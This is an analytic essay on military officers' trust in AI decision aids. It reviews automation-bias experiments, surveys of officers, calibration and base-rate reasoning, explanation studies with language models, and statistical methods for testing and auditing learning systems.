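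Before the task, the American students reported the most general trust in automation and the Turkish students the least. The difference between the Americans and the Taiwanese was barely statistically significant, and would not have been significant after a standard correction for three comparisons. After the students used the target finder, the Americans and Taiwanese did not differ in their trust in it, but the Americans trusted it more than the Turkish students did.

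These results are little evidence of a military advantage. The participants were students, and none came from China or Russia, the rivals the Third Offset was meant to counter. The paper reports ratings of trust but not performance. Van Den Bosch wrote that operators from honor cultures needed more training to reach equal trust, but that was a prediction from the theory, since the experiment did not measure how long participants took to reach a given level of trust.

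More trust was also not always better. The Americans trusted the target finder more than the Turkish students did, even when four in five of its yellow warnings were false. If an army's officers behaved this way, it would adopt bad software as readily as good software.

Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2020) again compared 120 people from each of the three countries in *Influence of culture, transparency, trust, and degree of automation on automation use*. They conceded that they could not rule out differences between the college populations unrelated to national culture, such as computer skills or experience with automation.

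Two other results from the first experiment are more useful to an army. Students trusted the second aid most when it only highlighted a danger and left them to fix it, and least when it only rerouted the drones itself, which fits what Van Den Bosch said about control. When the aid only highlighted dangers, trust did not differ between the three countries, so changing the design removed a gap that he had attributed to culture.

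Taiwanese and Turkish students trusted the target finder more when the drones flew faster, although the target finder had not improved. Chien and colleagues suggest that the busier students had less attention left to scrutinise its advice. The American students' ratings did not change with speed, but a staff in any country could come to trust a machine more during a hectic night for the same reason.

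### Eyes, instruments and institutional pressure

Distrust can also persist when a machine is nearly always right. Biggs and Lee cite the US Naval Aviation Safety Center, which ranked spatial disorientation as the leading human cause of the most serious class of naval aviation accidents. Pilots flying in the dark or without visual reference points may keep believing their eyes when the instruments contradict them. They learn in training that their senses can deceive them, so ignorance is unlikely to explain the error.

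The lesson applies only partly to planning. An altimeter measures current height, and engineers can check its reading against a known height. The crossing program forecasts what enemy gunners will do, and an officer looking at the far bank may well have better evidence than the program uses.

A combat system that reports what its sensors detect is closer to the altimeter. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead.

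Officers may also use a system for reasons that have little to do with their opinion of it. Lee and Zo (2017), in *Assimilation of military group decision support systems in Korea*, surveyed 248 current or former users of the South Korean army's tactical command information system to learn what led people to make it part of their work. Institutional pressure had the strongest influence on how users took up the system's features, ahead of technical infrastructure and support from senior leaders.

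Boggess reports that the quality of the system's information mattered least in this study. He inferred that operators find it hard to judge that quality, and that they may therefore accept a system's output without moral review. The first inference is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. All 248 people had used the same system, so the quality of its information probably varied too little between users to predict much. The survey also concerned adoption of a system, which is different from accepting its advice. An officer may use a system daily because the division commander insists on it and still reject half of its recommendations.

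The finding shows why usage figures are a poor measure of trust. If a headquarters reports that every brigade now uses the crossing program, that may only be because brigade commanders were ordered to use it. Pressure can also be less direct. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) notes research suggesting that people sometimes trust AI because they have watched others use it, and he expects this effect to be strong in armed forces, where leaders set the norms.

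### What officers say they trust

Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, ran one of the few experiments on senior officers' trust in AI. In October 2023 he surveyed students at the Army and Naval War Colleges, some of whom will become generals and admirals. Each officer read nine short scenarios in which the Army adopts a new AI technology during a large war against an equal opponent. Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the scenarios, including the technology's purpose, precision, autonomy and regulation, and the number of civilians killed. The officers rated their trust in the technology from 1 to 5, and he rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1.

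The table gives the average effect of changing one feature while the others varied.

| Change in the scenario | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| Most civilian casualties instead of fewest | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with people | −0.09 |
| Collecting intelligence instead of carrying out strikes | +0.07 |
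| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

Civilian casualties had by far the largest effect, equal to about 1.2 points on the original five-point scale. Officers were especially wary of machines that carried out strikes with full autonomy. Whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space made no clear difference, nor did whether China or Russia had also adopted it. The result for China and Russia counts against the common expectation that fear of falling behind will make officers trust AI.

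The officers' average trust scores were fairly favourable, although Lushenko emphasises their scepticism. On a scale where 0.5 is neutral, trust was 0.70 with maximum precision and 0.59 even with full autonomy. It fell to 0.47 when civilian casualties were highest.

*Trust but Verify*, an earlier Modern War Institute article about the survey, reports a sample of nearly one hundred officers, who do not represent the armed forces as a whole. It describes the subject as teaming with machines on the battlefield, while the 2026 paper describes it as strategic decision-making. The scenarios fit the first description better because they concern a technology that armies field for tasks such as strikes or relaying communications. Lushenko argues that the same attitudes probably apply at every level of war, and he invites researchers who disagree to test scenarios about strategic decisions. Until someone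 does, the survey is only indirect evidence about officers' trust in a program that recommends a plan.

Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. But a weapon that predictably kills many civilians may be performing as expected, so the fall in trust when casualties are high looks more like moral disapproval than doubt about reliability. Better test results would ease doubts about reliability but would not reassure an officer who finds the expected deaths unacceptable.

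Lushenko cites a 2025 study by Miron and colleagues in which senior British officers drew on largely the same considerations. In November 2023 he repeated his own survey with nearly 500 American university students training to become officers. According to Modern War Institute, the students trusted the technologies more than the senior officers he surveyed did, and were more willing to work with less accurate ones, particularly when these contributed most to the mission. This could reflect age or inexperience of command, and one survey is not enough to separate the two.

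Trust also depends on who is in danger. The same article cites a study by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald of the American troops who coordinate air support with ground forces. These troops preferred crewed aircraft to drones when soldiers on the ground were under fire. Drone operators disputed the findings, but if the pattern is general, a commander may use a planning program for supply convoys and set it aside for a river crossing under fire.

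### Whether stated trust predicts use

These surveys all measured opinions, and officers do not always act on their opinions. Lushenko (2023) warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers may approve technologies they do not trust, and called this a serious problem. Doing so can be rational, since a commander may have no time for anything else, but it makes approval weak evidence of trust.

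In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, to compare what they said with what they did when advice was wrong. The comparison group was 702 civilians from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. All the civilians were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants had seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After each answer, a human analyst or an AI system usually gave a recommendation, which the experimenters had made right or wrong at random. Participants could then change their answer. In the instructions, the experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested.

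The cadets and civilians expressed almost the same trust in AI in general, at 0.61 and 0.59 respectively on a scale from 0 to 1. But on the easier images, where people could check the answer for themselves, the estimated chance of following wrong AI advice was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians. Being a cadet predicted whether someone would follow wrong advice, while attitude to AI and knowledge and experience of it did not.

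This is the best available evidence that stated trust is a poor predictor of reliance, but the questions were about AI in general, and a question about the adviser in the experiment might have predicted behaviour better. Cadets and civilians also differed in ways the overall score did not show. Cadets were both more excited about AI and more worried about its dangers, and on balance they disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while civilians agreed.

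Responses to good advice are harder to assess. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and they conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more open to good advice. But they counted a rejection whenever the advice was correct and the person kept the original answer. The analysis includes 516 cadet trials, which is close to the total one would expect if it covered all the easier images with AI advice. The count therefore seems to include trials in which the cadet had already answered correctly and had no reason to change. The real rejection rate is probably much lower, and it could differ between the groups.

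The cadets also changed their answers more often when the instructions called the adviser extensively tested (8.5 per cent of cases) than when they called it still under test (4.6 per cent). The description made little difference to the civilians, and the cadets showed no clear preference between AI and a human analyst. The cadets' response to the description suggests that the service record proposed by the Defense Science Board would influence officers. However, the experimenters had set the accuracy of the advice independently of the description, so the description was no guide to whether the advice was right. A supplier's exaggerated claims could influence a brigade staff in the same way.

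Kahn and colleagues think that West Point's training in decision-making and AI may explain the cadets' resistance to bad advice. Their comparison cannot establish this, because people were not randomly assigned to the academy and the two groups took the test three years apart. The cadets were also much better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly. The civilians identified 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. People who can identify an aircraft themselves have less reason to accept wrong advice about it. The difference between the groups remained after adjustment for practice scores, but those scores came from only five images, so they are a rough measure of skill.

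One of the experimenters, Michael Horowitz, told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Serving staff officers have more experience and often less instruction in AI, so they might do better or worse. A commander choosing a crossing would also face a harder test than the cadets did, because the commander would have no clear picture of the right answer to check the program's advice against.

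## Matching trust to the machine's reliability

Van Den Bosch wanted leaders to show "prudent trust", but he didn't explain how to distinguish it from excessive trust before the outcome is known. Lee and See had already worked out much of this in *Trust in automation* (2004), which describes three ways in which trust can fail to match what a machine can do.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

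Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the machine's capability. When trust exceeds capability, people misuse the machine. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to notice a fault in the automatic navigation and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. When trust falls short of capability, people reject machines that could have helped them, as operators in some paper mills did with automated controllers.

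Trust can be well calibrated on average but badly wrong in particular conditions. Suppose the crossing program picks the better site 90 per cent of the time on clear nights, when it has fresh drone footage, and 55 per cent of the time on cloudy nights, when the drones can't fly. Clear and cloudy nights are equally common. An officer expects the program to be right 75 per cent of the time on clear nights and 70 per cent on cloudy ones. Trust and accuracy both average 72.5 per cent, so a survey about trust in the program overall would show no problem, even though the officer trusts it too little on clear nights and too much on cloudy ones. Lee and See call this poor resolution, meaning that a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust.

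Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular parts of a system or particular moments. An officer whose trust has high functional specificity might trust the program's estimates of march times but doubt its guesses about enemy guns, instead of holding one opinion of the whole system. With high temporal specificity, trust also responds to changes from moment to moment, such as the loss of a drone.

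People find it hard to judge the parts of a system separately. In an experiment reported in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), which was funded by the US Air Force, 161 students supervised four simulated drones that labelled vehicles as friendly or enemy. For some students all four drones were always right, while for others one drone was right only 70 per cent of the time. Students who did not know the accuracy rates gave the four drones similar trust ratings, so one bad drone lowered trust in three perfect ones. Students who learned the rates beforehand and received feedback after each answer gave ratings closer to each drone's real accuracy, but their performance improved only slightly. Likewise, a brigade staff that catches the crossing program misplacing a battery of guns may stop using the program's march tables, even though the tables are fine.

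Van Den Bosch wanted the Army to begin by developing a leader's "propensity to trust". That seems the wrong place to start, because a leader who is more trusting in general would trust both good and bad advice more. However, Lee and See report an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53 per cent of its failures, while low scorers detected 19 per cent. This is one surprising result, and they suggest, as an explanation to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation.

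### When to follow the advice

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a classic account in which people decide whether to delegate by comparing their trust in the automation with their confidence in themselves. This comparison becomes a usable rule if trust and self-confidence are both expressed as probabilities of being right in the case at hand. A person then follows the machine's advice when the machine is more likely to be right than they are. Suppose the program recommends the northern site, the commander prefers the southern one, and exactly one of the two sites is right. The commander should follow the program if its chance of being right, *p*, is above 50 per cent.

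That threshold assumes that both mistakes cause equal losses. If they don't, the commander should accept the advice when *p* is greater than *A*/(*A* + *R*), where *A* is the loss from accepting wrong advice and *R* is the loss from rejecting right advice. This rule has the same form as the earlier one for filtering patrol reports.

In the earlier example, where the program is right 80 per cent of the time and the commander 70 per cent, the program was right in about 63 per cent of their disagreements. Assume that this figure holds whichever site it recommends, and that a mistaken northern crossing, under the guns, does twice as much harm as a mistaken southern one. When the program recommends the north, *A* is twice *R* and the threshold is 67 per cent, so the commander should reject the advice even though it is probably right. When the program recommends the south, the threshold falls to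 33 per cent and the commander should accept. An officer may therefore overrule a program with a better record than his own without distrusting it.

Estimating *p* is hard because it has to reflect everything the commander knows about tonight, including the cloud and the patrol report that never reached the program. Memory is a poor guide, since *Belief Updating and Delegation* notes that people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy lean towards its latest results. Three good recommendations in a week might therefore lead an officer to overrate the fourth. The commander can also postpone the choice and send another patrol, which makes sense if the delay would do less harm than the mistakes it is likely to prevent.

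### Why one accuracy figure misleads

The single accuracy figure that suppliers and testers often give for a tool can mislead if it is used as *p*. Suppose a tool examines satellite images and flags sites as military. It detects 90 per cent of military sites and wrongly flags 10 per cent of civilian ones. It therefore classifies 90 per cent of all sites correctly, whatever the mix. But how far a commander should believe a flag depends heavily on the base rate, the share of sites that are military. The table shows the results for 1,000 sites.

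| Base rate | Military sites flagged | Civilian sites flagged | Share of flags that are wrong | Share of unflagged sites that are military |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% | 1.2% |
| 2% | 18 | 98 | 84% | 0.2% |

The tool is the same in every row. Around a large army base, where half the sites may be military, nine flags in ten are correct. In a city where one site in fifty is military, more than four flags in five fall on civilian sites, because there are so many of them to misidentify. A program that never flagged anything would be useless, yet it would be right about 98 per cent of the sites in that city.

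The last column shows that as the tool's flags become less reliable, the absence of a flag becomes more reliable. An officer in the city has good reason to believe the tool when it doesn't flag a building, but little reason to believe it when it does. A single level of trust, even one that matched the tool's 90 per cent exactly, would be wrong in both cases.

The threshold for acting on a flag also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If hitting a civilian site were nine times as bad as sparing a military one, the threshold would be a 90 per cent chance that the site is military. A flag near the army base only just reaches that threshold, and the other two fall far short. The law of war sets further conditions on a strike that no such weighting can express.

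A second source can help. Military sites are nine times as likely as civilian ones to get a flag, so each flag multiplies the odds that a site is military by nine. At a base rate of 10 per cent, the odds begin at 1 to 9, and one flag makes them even. A second flag, from a source with the same error rates and independent errors, raises them to 9 to 1, a probability of 90 per cent. At a base rate of 2 per cent, two flags raise the probability to only 62 per cent. An analyst who looks at the same image adds much less, because the analyst and the machine are likely to make some of the same errors.

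In war the base rate is a guess, and an enemy can change it by building dummy sites or moving headquarters into apartment blocks. A staff can still ask for the two error rates separately, ask how the tester obtained them, and calculate the share of flags that would be wrong at a low and a high estimate of the base rate. If that share ranges from 50 to 84 per cent across plausible estimates, the commander knows that a flag is only a reason to look more closely.

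### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means depending on a machine more than its reliability in a given case justifies, and under-reliance means depending on it less than that reliability justifies. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) divides the errors that automation bias produces into commission errors, in which people follow a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, in which they miss something because the machine did not flag it. A commander who sends tanks over a damaged bridge on a program's advice makes a commission error, while a staff that never checks the bridge because no warning has appeared makes an omission error.

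Most experimenters measure these tendencies as the West Point researchers did, by planting errors in the advice and recording who changes an answer. Over-reliance is the share of people who abandon a right answer for wrong advice, and under-reliance is the share who keep a wrong answer despite right advice. A questionnaire cannot replace this test because calibration is a relation between trust and performance. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* criticizes much research for still measuring trust with a general self-report.

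The choice of denominator can greatly change the measured rate of over-reliance. In the West Point experiment, Kahn and colleagues counted over-reliance in 3.9 per cent of cadets' trials and 9.0 per cent of civilians' trials. These figures are about half the estimates of 8 and 18 per cent given earlier because they divide by all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and over-reliance was impossible. The experiment could not measure omission errors, because participants who received no recommendation had no opportunity to change their answers.

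How often people follow a machine is also a poor measure of how well they use it. Suppose two staffs each disagree with a program 100 times over a choice between two sites, and the program is right 80 times. Both staffs follow it 80 times. The first chooses at random when to follow it, accepts 64 of the 80 right recommendations and 16 of the 20 wrong ones, and so makes 68 correct decisions. The second accepts 76 right recommendations and 4 wrong ones, and makes 92 correct decisions. The first staff follows the program exactly as often as the program is right, yet does worse than a staff that always follows it, which would make 80 correct decisions. Calibrated trust is an accurate belief about how likely the program is to be right, and a commander who holds that belief should not try to follow the program's advice the same percentage of the time.

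### Knowledge of AI and the willingness to switch

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked whether knowing more about AI helps people judge when to rely on it. They gave the aircraft test later used at West Point to about 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. The samples were representative except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers. Each person judged ten aircraft after five practice images.

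Horowitz and Kahn expected a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overrate their grasp of it. They predicted that people who knew nothing about AI would be wary of it, people who knew a little would rely on it too much, and experts would fall in between. They measured AI background with an index that combined two quiz questions, how much people had heard about AI, and whether they had programmed or used AI applications. The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, rose to a peak of 25 per cent, and fell to 16 per cent at the top.

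This fits the prediction, but switching is not always over-reliance, because much of the advice was right and changing a wrong answer to a right one is good use of the machine. A further analysis partly separates the two. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than created one rose with AI background, from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent. There is also little data on real experts at the top of the curve, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly.

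Skill at the task also mattered. People who got every practice image wrong switched their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for people with a perfect score. The average score was 2.65 out of 5, about what guessing would produce, so most participants had good reason to doubt themselves.

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a fair stand-in for the military, because relatively junior personnel identify aircraft and nothing suggested that they would behave differently from the public. The West Point cadets later resisted wrong advice more than the public did, which casts doubt on that argument. Background in AI made no clear difference in that later comparison, but the analysis looked for a steady rise or fall and could have missed a curved relationship.

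Other evidence on trained people is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own field, while five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. This suggests that officers doing their own jobs would be less prone to automation bias than the public.

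But the medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which wrong advice had a large effect on professionals. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers. Very experienced readers did considerably better, but their share still fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

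### The Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment meant to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. In their account, an error by an automated aid set off a series of human and machine failures, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made those failures worse.

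The machine erred first, and the crews then relied on its wrong output. The coalition controlled the air and nearly every aircraft that a battery tracked was friendly, so even a system that rarely mistook an aircraft for a missile could produce hostile labels that were often wrong. Much of the problem lay with the organisation, which had made the automated settings its normal practice, rather than with operators who trusted the system too much.

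The *Vincennes* shootdown, which killed all 290 people aboard the Iranian airliner, is close to the opposite case because, according to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system had identified the aircraft correctly. The crew decided to fire without a recommendation from the system. That makes it a human failure to use correct data, which is somewhat different from rejecting a machine's advice.

The Patriot crews needed better identification and a different default, while the *Vincennes* crew needed to read correct data properly under stress. An army that studied only Patriot might teach operators to doubt their screens, which would have been unsafe on the *Vincennes*. If it studied only the *Vincennes*, it might teach them to defer to their screens, which would have been unsafe with Patriot.

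### Confidence ratings and language-model advice

Few experiments have tested remedies on military staffs. CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, observes that defence research has focused more on features meant to build trust into the system, such as explainability, than on studying trust in human-machine teams. Most of the useful measurements therefore come from medicine and online experiments.

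*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 that shows how harmful fluent advice can be when it is wrong. Forty-four doctors diagnosed six written cases after taking a 20-hour course on AI, which included training in evaluating its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent did. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others, after adjustment. If the errors did no harm in the other three cases, the loss in the affected ones was about 28 points. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course reduced the damage, but the course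 did not prevent it.

Showing people how confident the machine is often changes what they accept without improving what they decide. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises an experiment in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more readily than low-confidence ones but made no better decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. A low confidence rating on the crossing program's estimate of where the guns are is little use to a staff with no better estimate. The same paper reports that hedged wording made people less likely to accept AI answers but did not improve people's accuracy. A supplier can easily make a language model hedge more, but this helps only if the hedges appear mainly on wrong answers.

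A rating from outside the model worked better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from a later version of ChatGPT, and planted errors in three of the recommendations. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating coloured red, amber or green, which was the average from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

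This is encouraging and makes sense in terms of resolution, because doctors could use the light to tell which recommendations to doubt. The trial cannot separate the light's effect from that of the benchmark figure. Researchers had also inserted the errors into ChatGPT's advice, and other models may catch such errors more easily than mistakes they would make themselves.

### Explanations

Whether explanations produce the right amount of trust, as many military writers expected, depends heavily on their form. For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 real cases each. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left the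 model's natural mistakes in place.

| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The radiologists got the best results with step-by-step reasoning, but GPT-4's advice was also more accurate in that format. A comparison restricted to cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format found no significant benefit from the reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this restriction also removes cases where the AI could have made the most difference. It is therefore uncertain whether the explanation itself helped.

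The radiologists who saw a ranked list followed wrong first choices far more often than the other groups did, even though the list gave them alternatives to compare. This is a concern for planning tools because military planners often ask software to rank several courses of action. If officers respond as the radiologists did, the list could make the top plan look as though it had already been compared with the others and found better.

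Explanations seem to help most when they make an answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. An explanation such as "The engineers rated the bridge at sixty tonnes on Tuesday" takes a minute to verify if it links to their report. A paragraph on why the enemy has probably moved the guns may take as long to verify as making an independent assessment.

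An experiment summarised in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) found that explanations from language models increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanations were visibly inconsistent. An army should therefore want a program that cites its sources, such as patrol reports, and leaves contradictions visible, even if users would prefer a smoother account.

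In an experiment described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were equally confident in their decisions and reported similar reliance on the AI whether they received an explanation of its uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict or no explanation. Their confidence averaged about 5.8 out of 7 when the advice was right and 5.7 when it was wrong. The difference was statistically significant but far too small to warn anyone of a mistake.

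### Deciding first and training on failures

Writing down a choice before seeing the program's is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts the automatic acceptance of advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, lists cognitive forcing and second opinions among the methods with positive results, and displays of uncertainty and several kinds of explanation among those with no effect. *AI Watchdog* likewise reports that, in single decisions, forcing reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But it cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias in judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among participants who do not much enjoy effortful thinking.

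The aircraft test gives another reason for caution, because it found over-reliance even though everyone committed to an answer before seeing any advice. Deciding first may also lead officers to defend a bad first choice. It is still a sensible habit for a staff with hours to choose a crossing, though less so for a crew with seconds to act.

Training people on a machine's failures plausibly helps them match their trust to its reliability, but the evidence is mostly indirect. In the mammogram experiment, the system's first ten suggestions were all correct, which established its credibility before the errors began. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that early experience with a system strongly shapes how people use it later.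 An officer who first sees the crossing program in a polished demonstration may therefore be slow to notice when it fails.

A better introduction would include planted errors, in exercises where the staff learns the right answer afterwards. The errors should resemble the program's real ones and occur under the same conditions, such as cloud, stale footage or dummy guns. From random errors, officers would learn only general suspicion, and they would reject more right advice as well as more wrong advice. Trainers would need to measure how often officers rejected each kind, before and after the exercise, to know whether it had improved judgment or only lowered trust. They would also need to keep updating the exercises, because officers can practise only on failures that someone has already found, and a new version of the program may fail in new ways.

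## Testing and auditing systems that keep changing

Trainers can plant realistic errors only if testers have found out how the current version of the program fails. In its 2016 study, the Defense Science Board called the Pentagon's methods "inadequate for testing software that learns and adapts". What such software learns can depend on the order in which it receives data, so two copies of the crossing program that were identical in spring could recommend different sites by autumn after different exercises. Testers may also have no single correct answer to compare the recommendations with.

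### The Defense Science Board's proposals

The Pentagon separates developmental testing, which shows whether a system meets its design requirements, from operational testing, which shows whether it does what its users need. The Board thought this strong separation conflicted with the best known ways of developing adaptive software. It wanted testing to begin early and continue throughout a system's life. Commercial developers release the core of a program first, collect users' reactions and add functions in small steps. The Board proposed that the Pentagon do the same, and go back to the previous version whenever users found the new one's behaviour unacceptable.

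Testers would do much of their work in simulation, running thousands of random but realistic scenarios and measuring the results statistically. They would then hold live tests at the extremes of the system's range to see whether real behaviour matched the simulation. Even thousands of trials would not reliably show how the current system behaves if the simulator is outdated, and the Board complained that some programmes built models early and then failed to update them as the design changed.

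The Board also wanted red teams, independent groups that attack a system as an enemy would, at every stage of development. One worry was that an enemy could "mis-train" a learning system by showing it misleading circumstances. For example, enemy gunners might hold their fire for a month whenever a small unit used the northern bridge. The program would learn that the bridge was safe, and a tester who compared its forecasts with events would find them accurate until the whole brigade crossed and the gunners opened fire.

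The Board chose logistics for trying out the new methods because clear measures exist and experienced logisticians can readily judge a supply plan. A river crossing under fire is harder to measure and judge. The Board acknowledged that testing learning systems still needed research and suggested starting from the way people qualify other people, who are also learning systems.

### A credentials standard and what its auditors would check

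Van Den Bosch made a similar proposal a year later. At the end of his chapter in White's volume he recommended, among other things, a "credentials standard" for autonomous systems, with an initial validation and recurring audits of machine learning to identify "divergent behavior". He gave it a single clause and did not say who would run the audits, how often, or against what baseline they would judge divergence.

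If a program has learned that engineers build floating bridges more slowly in cold water, it has improved, even though it now differs from the version the Army validated. Van Den Bosch expected that machines might sometimes be right to identify divergent behaviour in their leaders. An auditor who treated every departure from past behaviour or human practice as a fault would undo useful learning. A better audit compares the program's behaviour with stated limits and, where they exist, with results.

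Credentials suit people better than software, partly because a qualified officer changes slowly and one officer's bad habit affects only one headquarters. A software update can change a program overnight in forty brigades and give all of them the same fault. Auditors should therefore check the program after every significant change as well as on a regular schedule.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets rules for operational tests of AI, supplies much of the detail that Van Den Bosch left out. Applied to the crossing program, its requirements suggest that an auditor should check:

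- which version is running, what has changed since validation, and whether the copy on the brigade's computers is a compressed form of the one that testers examined;
- whether testers withheld their problems from the developer, so that nobody could train the program on them;
- whether tonight's data still resemble the test data, or have drifted because, say, a new type of drone now supplies most of the reports;
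- how the program copes with false or poisoned data;
- whether officers notice when it goes outside the conditions it was tested in;
- whether the staff can actually return to an earlier version, which an auditor should confirm by doing it.

How much a recurring audit detects depends on its size. Suppose the program broke a firm limit, such as the bridge's load rating, in 2 per cent of plans at validation. An auditor examines 100 new plans each month and raises an alarm if six or more break a limit. An unchanged program would cause a false alarm only about once in 65 months. The chance of an alarm in any one month would be 94 per cent if the rate rose to 10 per cent, but only 21 per cent if it rose to 4 per cent, so the smaller increase could easily go undetected for several months.

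### What a run of clean trials establishes

Initial validation has a similar limit. If a program fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

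| Trials, all without failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate may be far below 1 per cent, but a rate above 1 per cent would have produced at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. A single failure in the 300 raises this upper bound to about 1.6 per cent, and testers would then need about 470 trials in total, with no further failure, to bring it back to 1 per cent. Even a 1 per cent failure rate may be too high, because a headquarters that asked for 100 recommendations a day would get one bad one a day on average.

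The calculation assumes the trials are independent. If testers run ten crossings thirty times each with small changes in the weather, they have 300 results but perhaps little more evidence than from ten trials. It also assumes testers recognise every failure. They can easily count plans that put a seventy-tonne tank on a sixty-tonne bridge, but they will often disagree about whether a plan was unwise. The bound is therefore most useful for breaches of firm limits.

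Strictly, each update resets the count of trials to zero. A program that changes with every use stays in the first row of the table, because each version has at most one trial. This is the Board's question in statistical terms, and the safest answer is to freeze a version long enough to test it. Testers could then give the next version the same 300 problems. If it passes them all, it has its own bound of 1 per cent, provided the developer has not used those problems to tune it. After several rounds in which only versions that pass reach the troops, the set becomes a weaker test, and testers need new problems.

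The Board favoured designs made of separate modules, partly so that an upgrade would not require retesting the whole system. This works when developers change the map display and leave the route planner as it was. It helps much less when they retrain a large neural network, since retraining can change its output for almost any input.

A new theatre weakens the bound even if the software stays the same. Suppose 270 of the 300 trials took place on dry nights and 30 during floods. The bound for flood conditions alone is 10 per cent, so a brigade sent to a delta that floods every night has much weaker evidence than the bound from all 300 trials implies. If the river there freezes and no trial included ice, the tests establish no bound for nights when it is frozen.

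An enemy who adapts is a harder problem, because the bound applies to situations drawn at random and an enemy chooses them. Suppose the program fails only when dummy guns stand in a particular pattern, which occurs in one situation in 500. Testers would have a 55 per cent chance of completing 300 random trials without meeting it. An enemy who discovered the pattern could arrange it at every crossing. Red teams are more likely to find such weaknesses because they look for them deliberately, but if they find none, testers cannot infer a failure rate from that result.

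### Whether an audit trail justifies more trust

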